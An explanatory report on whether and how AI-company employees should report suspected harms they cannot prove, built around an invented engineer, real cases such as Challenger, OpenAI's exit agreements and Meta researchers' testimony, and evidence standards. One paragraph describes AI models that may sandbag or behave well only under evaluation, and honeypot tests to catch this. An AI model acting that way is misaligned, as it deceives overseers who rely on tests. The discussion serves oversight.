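# Reporting Suspected Harm Inside an AI Company When the Evidence Falls Short of Proof

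## What it means to suspect harm and be unable to prove it

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger in one's own organisation to someone, inside or outside it, who can act on the report. Whistleblowers at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often have a danger to report rather than a crime, and often cannot prove it. The evidence may be thin, it may be in data they do not have permission to open, or it may not exist yet because nobody has been harmed. The employee has to decide whether to give a warning that may be wrong, and managers and directors then have to decide how to respond.

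In an invented case, Ines is an engineer at a company whose chatbot has 10 million weekly users. She maintains the feature that lets the chatbot remember earlier conversations, and her work allows her to read samples of the usage logs with names removed. In spring the company released an update that gave the chatbot a longer memory and a warmer tone. Over the next six weeks, the number of accounts that an automatic detector flagged for possible psychosis or mania rose from about 16,000 to about 20,000 a week. Ines read 60 of the flagged conversations. In 22 of them, a user expressed a belief that sounded delusional, the chatbot went along with it, and the user came back over the following days more frightened and more certain of the belief.

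Ines suspects that the update makes some people's crises worse, but she cannot show it. People who are already unwell may seek out a chatbot that remembers them, in which case the crisis leads to the use. The company also gained users during those weeks, and a colleague adjusted the detector. Her 60 conversations leave out anyone whom the chatbot calmed down before the detector noticed. The logs end when the user closes the app, so she doesn't know what happened to any of these people afterwards. Because the company released the update in stages, somebody could learn more by comparing users who had it with similar users who did not, but the product team holds that data and Ines has no access to it.

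The case is made up, but its scale is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Among 10 million users, that would be 7,000 people. Suppose all 7,000 are in a real crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag 6,300 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, so roughly six in ten flags will be wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Expert judgment does not settle the matter either, since clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies in such conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

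### Who decides, and who sees

Ines cannot withdraw the update herself. Her manager can give her time to look further or tell her to get back to work. A safety team tests the system and recommends safeguards. Compliance and legal staff work out the company's duties and may investigate a complaint. Executives choose what to release and when. The board of directors oversees the executives and can replace them, but it relies on them for most of its information.

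The largest developers have written some of this down. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards for new capabilities, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Anthropic asks for more in special cases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say over who sits on the board, must both approve going ahead when the case for it rests partly on how little risk the company adds to what already exists. Companies wrote these rules for severe dangers from new capabilities. A worry like Ines's may well go through ordinary product management instead, where nobody is formally responsible for saying no.

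The people who know the evidence best usually advise, and others decide. One case shows how contested this can become, although the danger there came from a user rather than from the system alone. In June 2025 OpenAI's automatic systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the same person killed eight people, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, implies that the employees themselves decided against a report. The Decoder attributed the decision to management.

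Victims and witnesses have since sued. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty complaints filed in September allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the investigators report to him and that the head of that department had no part in the decision. Whoever is right, the June 2025 warning is easy to misread now that the outcome is known. To judge it fairly, one would want to know in how many similar cases the staff had reviewed an account and no violence followed, but the coverage doesn't give that number.

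Employees tend to see trouble early because they have access to test results and logs and hear their colleagues' informal arguments. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often the only people able to identify a model's risks are those who helped create it. Outsiders have little information. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, cite an index on which major developers averaged 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use.

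Bommasani and colleagues also observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from technology. Insiders can still have a head start in some cases, because the two groups see different things. A psychiatrist may notice that three patients this month talk about the same chatbot, and will know how each of them is doing, but not whether three is a lot. Ines can count thousands of flagged accounts but does not know how any of those people are doing.

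### How sure is sure enough

In this report, whistleblowing includes both an email from Ines to her manager and a call to a newspaper. Escalation means taking a concern to a higher or more independent decision-maker after a lower one has not resolved it. For example, Ines escalates if her manager replies that the numbers are noise and she then writes to the head of safety. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other punishment for making a report, such as the manager cutting Ines's bonus because she wrote the email.

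How strong her evidence has to be is a separate matter, and law and everyday reasoning offer several standards.

| Standard | What it requires | What it would look like for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Some fact that makes the harm a live possibility | The weekly count of flagged accounts jumps after the update, and she has not yet looked further |
| Reasonable belief | Facts on which a person with the same knowledge and training could hold the belief, even if it proves wrong | She has read 60 conversations, found the same pattern in 22, and considered the other explanations |
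| More likely than not | A probability above one half once the evidence on both sides is in | The staged release shows more crises among users with the update than among similar users without it, though the two groups are not perfectly alike |
| Clear and convincing | A high probability, well above one half | The company assigns the two versions at random, clinicians who do not know who had which find more people getting worse with the update, and a second trial agrees |

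Courts decide most civil disputes on whether a claim is more likely true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for certain weightier questions, including fraud in many states, though lawyers don't agree on what probability that means. Criminal conviction requires the still higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody needs to meet the criminal standard to raise a safety concern, though people who say "prove it" sometimes seem to have it in mind.

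The other standards in the table measure how likely the harm is, while reasonable belief concerns the grounds a person had at the time. Ines can reasonably believe that the update hurts people and turn out to be mistaken, whereas a colleague who dislikes chatbots and guesses right without having looked at anything did not hold a reasonable belief. This difference matters in practice because the main whistleblower proposals before the US Congress hold workers to a reasonable-belief standard, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes with approval.

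The wording of the claim also matters a great deal. "The update is making people psychotic" is a causal claim, and Ines is far from establishing it. She can almost prove today that "flags rose by a quarter after the update, I found a worrying pattern in 22 of 60 conversations, and nobody has run the comparison that would tell us why." This second version may be all she needs, and it shifts some of the burden of proof (the duty to establish a claim with evidence of a given strength) towards the people who hold the data.

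### Speaking, protection and action

People discussing cases like this one tend to treat three questions as one: whether the evidence justifies speaking up, whether the law protects the person who does, and whether the company should act. The same evidence can support different answers to these questions.

Whether Ines is justified in speaking depends on what she has seen, how bad the harm would be if it were real, and whom she tells. She needs little more than a suspicion to ask the safety team to run the comparison, because if she is wrong, a colleague loses an afternoon. She needs far more evidence to make a public accusation, because it can hurt people who did nothing wrong, frighten users whom the chatbot helps, and make the next warning easier to dismiss.

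Legal protection can depend on the subject of the report and who receives it, as well as on how well founded it is. In a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold, a company's own tests show that its new model, with a bit of manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. An employee reports this in confidence to a government agency. Hardly anyone would call that report unjustified, but when Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, it was doubtful that the employee would have had any remedy after being fired, because it was unclear that the company had broken a law. A plainer example of this gap, from Bommasani and colleagues, is that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous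 without being illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has closed part of the gap for the most catastrophic risks, but Ines's concern, though serious, looks quite different from those.

How much evidence the company should need before taking a step depends mainly on how much effort and disruption the step involves. Running the comparison takes little effort, and an unexplained rise in flags is reason enough to do it. Restoring the old version for the flagged accounts requires stronger evidence. Withdrawing the feature from 10 million people requires stronger evidence still, since some of them may be better off with it. The company can therefore reasonably decline to withdraw a product even when someone was right to report a concern about it. But it can be wrong to do nothing merely because the report would not win in court.

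In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI said that the user's activity had not met its threshold for contacting the police, which The Decoder quotes as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others." That threshold governed when the company would act, a decision that also involved users' privacy. One can think it too high, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold to replace it, but employees did not have to meet it to raise the matter with one another. A manager who tells Ines "you can't prove that" makes the mistake of holding her question to the standard for a product recall. Ines would make the opposite mistake if she concluded that the company had to do what she wanted because she was right to ask.

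### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Much of the present debate goes back to a few weeks in 2024 and to the agreement that OpenAI put in front of departing employees. In May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Bullock and Arnold note that the terms would have ruled out even criticism based only on publicly known facts.

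Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He told the New York Times, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that in 2023 he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's nondisparagement agreement. He estimated that the equity he risked losing was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned.

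According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future and was not yet sure what he would want to say. He had no proof of a particular harm to publish, but he was worried about where the company was heading, and he put most of his wealth at risk to be free to speak if that worry became more definite. Even after his refusal, he was bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. He could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he could not publish any confidential information behind that judgement. Many insiders who suspect harm are in this position, and outsiders may think they have no evidence at all.

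OpenAI retreated within a week of Piper's article. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Agreements in which the promise was mutual were an exception, as NBC Los Angeles also reported. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision. Vox then published leaked company documents, including one from April 2023 with Altman's signature, and Business Insider reported that they called his statement into question. By the company's account, Kokotajlo never lost the money. But a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, and AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

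On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. They asked the companies for four commitments:

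- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with anyone's equity;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
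- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these is the most far-reaching, though the signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, and people disagreed about that from the start. OpenAI responded that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

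The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated." Bommasani and colleagues later took up the point, as did Bullock and Arnold. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would fill this gap.

The letter refers to "risk-related concerns" throughout but does not specify how well founded a concern must be to qualify for these protections. Companies have a legitimate interest in where that threshold is set. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a rule could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor and call it a warning. The Senate bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, wording that Bullock and Arnold expect to exclude fears of highly speculative future harms. The gravest risk in the letter, human extinction caused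 by losing control of autonomous AI systems, was among the hardest to describe specifically in 2024.

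## Judging how strong the evidence is

Describing a danger in specific terms requires evidence that AI companies often do not have. The harm may affect so few users that testers never see it. The people affected may have been in trouble for other reasons, and there may be no similar group of non-users to compare them with. A model may behave differently in tests than in use. The employee may not have access to the data that would settle the question, or the data may not exist. Simple arithmetic helps the employee judge how much they can still conclude.

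### Harms too rare for tests to find

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. If 10 million people each have one conversation a week, that makes about 100 cases a week. A tester who reads 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of seeing one, and a tester who reads 10,000 still has less than a 10% chance. The probability of seeing no case in n conversations is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 300,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 conversations, a tester needs to read about three times that many.

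The rule also works in reverse. If a test of n conversations turns up no case, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After a clean test of 1,000 conversations, the rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 cases a week among 10 million conversations. Even this assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the tester recognises every case. A tester who recognises only half of them needs 600,000 conversations rather than 300,000. So a manager who tells Ines that testing found no problem may be telling the truth and still give her very little reason to relax. From one frightening conversation, Ines can conclude that the rate isn't zero, but she can hardly estimate what it is.

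Because harmful conversations are rare, companies write test conversations that are likely to go wrong. OpenAI did this for mental health with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. An earlier version of its GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and an updated version did so in 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so neither percentage is a good guide to ordinary use. An employee who saw only the 27% might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was failing almost three in four users in distress.

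A model may also behave well because it has recognised a test. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns of models that deliberately underperform to hide what they can do, or that behave well under evaluation while pursuing other goals in use. If an employee has grounds to suspect this, good test results are weaker evidence of safety, because a dangerous model could have produced them too. But the same suspicion could be used to dismiss any good result, so it needs its own evidence. Delaney and colleagues suggest looking at records of misbehaviour in actual use and at "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems nobody is watching. Outsiders can seldom help, because models that a company uses only internally get little outside scrutiny.

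### What a count leaves open

OpenAI's October 2025 figures are a good example of how little a large number can prove. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users. That means at least 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some people in more than one group.

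These numbers don't measure how much harm ChatGPT does. People suffer mental health crises everywhere, as OpenAI points out, and any product with 800 million users will reach many people who are having one. OpenAI could have published the same 0.07% if ChatGPT had caused 56,000 of the 560,000 possible crises each week, or if it had caused none and kept another 56,000 people from getting worse. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know how similar people fare without the chatbot, or how the same people were doing before they started using it.

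The improvement OpenAI reported has a similar gap. The company estimated that its update had cut undesirable replies in these areas by 65 to 80%, but that figure measures what the model wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. OpenAI also cautions that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the estimates a lot, and that future figures may not be comparable with these.

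Ines has this problem with her own count, which rose from 16,000 flagged accounts a week to 20,000. If the company grew from 9 million users to 10 million over the same weeks, growth alone would have brought the count to about 17,800. If her colleague's adjustment made the detector wrongly flag 12 rather than 10 of every 10,000 users who are not in crisis, that would add another 2,000. Together, these changes would account for all but about 200 of the 4,000 extra flags. But if the number of users barely changed and the adjustment made the detector flag fewer people, the rise would be much harder to explain away. Somebody at the company can look up both facts in an afternoon, and Ines should ask before she relies on the rise.

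### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. The new odds that a suspicion is true are the odds before the evidence multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false.

Suppose that before looking at any data, Ines gives a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that an update like this one makes users' crises noticeably worse. She then learns that neither growth nor the detector can explain the rise in flags. She judges such an unexplained rise to be six times as likely if the update does harm as if it doesn't, so the odds become 6 to 19, or 24%. Next, a colleague reads conversations from before and after the update, without knowing which are which, and finds more deepening delusions in the later ones. Ines judges this result to be four times as likely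 if the update does harm, which brings the odds to 24 to 19, or about 56%.

Neither finding is anywhere near proof, but together they have taken the suspicion from unlikely to slightly more likely than not. Where she ends up depends heavily on where she began:

| Probability before any evidence | After evidence six times likelier if the harm is real | After further independent evidence four times likelier |
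|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 5% | 24% | 56% |
| 20% | 60% | 86% |

A manager who has sat through many false alarms may start by putting the chance of harm at 1%, and a psychiatrist may start at 20%. Their estimates will still be far apart after they see the same evidence, and both may be reasonable. They can at least use the calculation to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how often updates hurt people.

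The multiplication is valid only if the two findings are independent, meaning that a mistake behind one would not also have produced the other. The adjusted detector might pick out longer and more disturbed conversations, which could have both raised the count and filled the later half of the colleague's pile with worse cases. If that makes the colleague's result only 1.5 times as likely with real harm as without it, the probability rises from 24% to 32%, not 56%. Groups of worried people often become too sure by counting the same evidence more than once, as when five colleagues who have all looked at the same chart treat their concerns as separate evidence.

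Evidence against the suspicion has to count as well. Suppose the product team compares users who had the update with similar users who did not, and finds no difference. If that result is a quarter as likely when the harm is real as when it isn't, Ines's estimate should drop from 24% to about 7%. All these inputs are guesses, and nobody should put "56%" in an email as though someone had measured it. How high the probability has to be before anyone acts is a separate question.

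### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, had advised against launching in the cold because they had good reasons, though no proof, to think it was unsafe.

Thiokol assembled each booster from stacked segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. Hot gas that got past both rings could burn through the side of the rocket. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) described what the Thiokol engineers knew, in a paper written with one of them, Roger Boisjoly. After a flight in January 1985, which followed exceptionally cold weather in Florida, Boisjoly found that gas had passed the first ring in two joints and burned the grease behind it black. The engineers calculated that the rings had been at 53°F at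 launch. Boisjoly suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal in time. A colleague, Arnie Thompson, tested this by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

The engineers also had evidence that pointed the other way. A flight in October 1985 had leaked gas with its rings at 75°F, although the soot was lighter and covered less of the joint. Four boosters that Thiokol had fired on the ground, with rings at 47 to 50°F, had not leaked.

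In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in a memo that a leak in one of these joints could mean "loss of human life". NASA received a summary of the problems in August and decided to keep flying during a redesign. In September Boisjoly listed the data the engineers might need to find the cause, including the air temperatures at earlier launches. The engineers never received any of it, according to Robison and colleagues.

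On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time. Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA by telephone that evening, and the vice president, Bob Lund, recommended against any launch with the rings colder than 53°F, the limit of their experience. Boisjoly later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had asked him to quantify his concerns, and that he had answered that he could not, because he had no data. He could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Somebody brought up the leak at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

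Thiokol's team then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, the senior manager present, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation, and NASA launched the next morning.

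Lund's explanation to the Presidential Commission is probably the most useful account of that night. He said that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. This time the managers found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He had not noticed the reversal at the time. Brian Russell, also of Thiokol, remembered the discussion as much like an ordinary readiness review, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking. But Lund's testimony is hard to dismiss, because he helped change the recommendation and was describing his own use of the wrong test.

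The test was also impossible to pass. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, suggested to Boisjoly that he had been looking for proof that the seals would fail, and that he could not have found it because five of them did not fail even on that launch. The engineers had evidence that cold made failure more likely, but even strong evidence of risk does not prove that a failure will happen.

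#### The charts and the missing flights

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, later put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. None of the 13 charts related damage to temperature across the shuttle's flights, and Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a single plot that did. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had ring temperatures for only two of the damaged flights and had asked for more data without success. They add that Tufte's own plot mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures, which can differ a good deal. At the January 1985 launch, the air was at 64°F and the rings at 53°F. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this reply, and he and his co-authors concede that the presentation could have been better. Still, it seems unfair to blame the engineers for leaving out data they had requested and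 not received.

Statisticians found a different fault. In a 1989 reanalysis of the launch decision, whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley write that the discussion that night drew on a plot of the flights with damaged rings. Damage appeared at both low and high temperatures, so people saw no sign of a temperature effect. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Robison and colleagues, who say the engineers were working with two temperatures. On either account, nobody had plotted the flights without damage, which would have shown the effect. According to the commission's count, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), rings were damaged on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, but on every colder launch.

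Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the records of 23 earlier launches to estimate that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, which they give as the temperature forecast that night. Waiting until it was 60°F would have lowered the estimate to about 2%. The 13% figure is rather uncertain, since they worked after the accident and had to extrapolate more than 20 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. If the estimate is right, engineers with all the data and the right method would have had to tell NASA that the launch would probably be fine. Their evidence would have fallen far short of a "more likely than not" standard, but they would still have been right to recommend a delay.

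### Research that never happened

Boisjoly at least knew of data that somebody could have sent him. Two former researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had prevented them from gathering evidence of harm.

In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) describes leading research on the safety of children who used Meta's virtual-reality headsets, and regularly seeing or hearing about children being bullied and sexually approached. Savage could not tell senators what share of children this happened to, because Meta "would not allow me to conduct this research." According to the testimony, a company lawyer decided which studies Savage could do, and Savage was told not to investigate the kinds of harm children experienced.

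*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) gives a similar account of lawyers who reviewed plans, data and reports at every stage. Sattizahn still got some results, including a survey in which 44% of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, most commonly rudeness (39%), though 14% reported physical sexual advances. Women reported anxiety or stress from such experiences about twice as often as men. He testified that Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from the research because it considered the answers too risky to have. He also said that when research in Germany found that underage children were receiving demands for sex acts and nude photos, Meta told him to erase the evidence.

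MyJoyOnline reports that Meta called the central claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, and said it had put no bans or limits on research. In SiliconANGLE's *Meta whistleblowers claim company buried information child safety* (2025), Meta spokesperson Dani Lever says the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since early 2022. Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed the account about Germany, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy laws, which require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. It also said its lawyers advise researchers and do not approve, reject or edit their work.

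Savage (2025) goes through these replies one at a time in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. Savage writes that the researchers had never alleged a blanket ban, and that in the German case they were interviewing the child's mother, who had consented. Even an approved study does not always take place. One project on how to establish users' real ages was dropped after approval. Meta's explanation is that it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates.

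Much of what both sides say could be true, since a company can approve 180 studies and still refuse an important one. The researchers spoke from first-hand experience and gave documents to Congress, which makes their account considerably more credible, but the two sides still contradict each other about what the lawyers did. The 44% figure also calls for caution because it comes from users' own reports and covers everything from rudeness to assault, and Sattizahn's statement gives no matching figure for other companies' headsets.

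For someone in Savage's position, a company's refusal to look for harm is usually weak evidence that the harm exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how much likelier the refusal is if the harm is serious than if it isn't, and a company that is afraid of leaks and lawsuits might refuse in both cases. Both researchers say that Meta tightened its control after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal research on teenagers in 2021. That tightening fits a general fear of leaks at least as well as it fits knowledge of any particular harm. Still, a company that refuses to look can't fairly cite the absence of bad findings as evidence of safety, and its refusal is a good reason to ask again in writing.

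Savage also partly got around the restrictions by reading public reviews of Meta's apps. Meta objected that reviews are not a reliable guide to users' ages. Savage replied that the aim had been to learn what kinds of harm children were encountering. The reviews could not show how common those harms were.

### Checks that cost little

Ines can do several things this week without opening any data she isn't allowed to see. Most importantly, she can look for evidence that she is wrong. She has read 60 flagged conversations, all from after the update, so she has no earlier ones to compare them with. If her permissions cover the older logs, she should also read 60 flagged conversations from before the update. If 20 of those follow the pattern that worried her, against 22 in the later sample, the pattern is probably normal for flagged conversations, and her case is much weaker. If only 8 do, chance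 alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, and she has evidence she can show people. She should also sample conversations that the detector did not flag, since those will include anyone the chatbot calmed down early.

She can then ask a colleague to repeat the reading. If she says "look how bad these are", the colleague will agree and she will learn very little. It is better to remove the dates, mix the earlier and later conversations, write down beforehand what counts as the pattern, and let the colleague sort the conversations alone. The two readers will not agree on every conversation, since even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about individual replies. She is checking whether the difference between the earlier and later conversations still appears when the second reader does not know what to expect.

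The product team has the data that would help most. For each stage of the release, Ines should ask only how many users had the update, how many did not, and how many in each group the detector flagged each week, all counted with the same version of the detector. She doesn't need names or conversations, which answers most privacy objections. If the team refuses, she should ask why, because a legal restriction and an unwillingness to find out call for different next steps. She should not borrow a colleague's login or copy logs to a private computer. That could harm users, and it would give the company a reason to discuss her conduct instead of her question. Keeping a short, dated note of each check and its result will save her work when she writes up the concern.

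When nobody inside the company is both able and willing to judge the matter, an employee can use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the employee sends a question through a tool based on Tor, software that hides where a message comes from. The question must not contain confidential information. AIWI and the employee choose independent experts, and AIWI contacts them and relays questions and answers so that the employee stays anonymous. When the service started, AIWI, then called OAISIS, invited questions on anything from technical safety and misuse to security weaknesses and lobbying (OAISIS, 2024). According to *Launching Third Opinion*, the service was partly meant to prevent "boy who cried wolf" situations and to spare companies leaks by people who only wanted to know whether their concerns were justified.

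Ines would have to word her question carefully, because mentioning a chatbot with 10 million users that gained a longer memory in spring would identify her employer and perhaps her. She could ask: "A detector for a rare condition flags a quarter more users after a product change. Which comparisons would separate an effect of the change from growth in users and changes to the detector?" A good statistician or psychiatrist can answer that, and might point out an explanation she has missed. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends seeing an independent lawyer too before escalating a high-stakes concern, and a lawyer is the right person to ask which records she may keep. The outside expert can check her reasoning but, without having seen the logs, can't check her facts, so she still depends on the product team for those.

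## Deciding whether to speak now or wait for more evidence

Suppose Ines has ruled out growth and the detector as explanations, and thinks there is a 24% chance that the update is making people's crises worse. She could write to the head of safety today or spend another month improving her evidence. If she speaks and the update is harmless, she has raised a false alarm. If she waits and it is hurting people, the result may be a missed harm, meaning a real harm that nobody warned about or that nobody acted on. She can't avoid both risks, because a rule that makes her slower to raise false alarms also makes her slower to warn of real harms.

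### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm mostly harms people other than those who raise it. If the company withdraws the longer memory, users who relied on it lose it, and some of them may have been using it to get through a bad year. The engineers who built the update spend weeks defending sound work. If a newspaper reports the story, people may still associate the product team with the accusation long after somebody has disproved it.

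Ines would also lose some credibility. A manager who has already spent two afternoons on her concerns and found nothing will probably give the next one less time, even though it might be more serious.

False alarms can also keep a safety team from investigating real problems. Suppose that over one quarter 40 employees each have a concern with a 10% chance of being right, and the team has time to investigate ten. About four of the concerns will be real. If all 40 employees report immediately and the team cannot tell the reports apart, it will investigate only one of the four real problems on average. If the employees first spend a few days checking and drop 30 of the 36 unfounded concerns, the team can investigate all ten that remain, including the four real ones. Someone who wants evidence before reporting may therefore care about harm just as much as someone who wants to report immediately.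 But checking first helps only if the employees are able to do it and the real problems can wait.

### What waiting costs

Ines cannot do the most important check herself because the product team has the data, so speaking up is the way to get the evidence. Managers who hold the data and tell an employee to come back with proof are asking her to do something only they can do.

The harm may also be permanent. A company that pauses a harmless feature can switch it back on the following month, but it can't undo a suicide, or a psychotic episode that led someone to lose a job and a marriage. And once a product is in use, getting better evidence often means waiting while more people are harmed. If the update makes 200 people a week seriously worse, Ines will have clearer data after watching the numbers for a month, but about 800 more people will have been harmed.

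Delay also favours whoever wants to ship. The update is already out and stays out until somebody decides otherwise, so a manager who wants to keep it doesn't have to win the argument. The manager can just ask for one more analysis, and may do so in good faith. Before a launch, the scheduled date has a similar effect, and the people who want to stop can end up having to prove that something will fail, as the Challenger engineers found.

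The cases for speaking now and for waiting are both persuasive, but they are mostly about different actions. Asking the safety team a short question risks almost none of the damage a false alarm can do. Deciding whether to go public is much harder, and philosophers have mostly written about that decision.

### De George's conditions for going public

The best-known test comes from the business ethicist Richard De George. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course page for engineers, lists his five conditions:

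1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior, made her objection clear, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. She has exhausted the other internal procedures, or used as many of them as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
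5. She has good reason to believe that going public will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

De George argues that the first three conditions make it permissible to go public, and that all five together make it obligatory. Summaries often omit this distinction. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle*, for example, presents all five as conditions for permission, which would forbid an employee to speak publicly without documented evidence that could convince an outsider. On De George's account, an employee who meets the first three conditions but lacks such evidence may go public but doesn't have to, because nobody has a duty to risk a career on a warning that outsiders have no reason to believe.

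Ines does not yet meet the conditions for permission, because she hasn't properly raised the matter with anyone. If her manager and the head of safety both turn her away, she will meet the second condition and perhaps the third. The first requires that the product *will* do serious harm, and Ines thinks there is about a one in four chance that it does. Read literally, this condition makes her permission to speak depend on a fact that nobody knows. It seems more sensible to require a reasonable belief that there is a serious risk, but that standard needs a threshold for how large the risk must be, and De George gives none.

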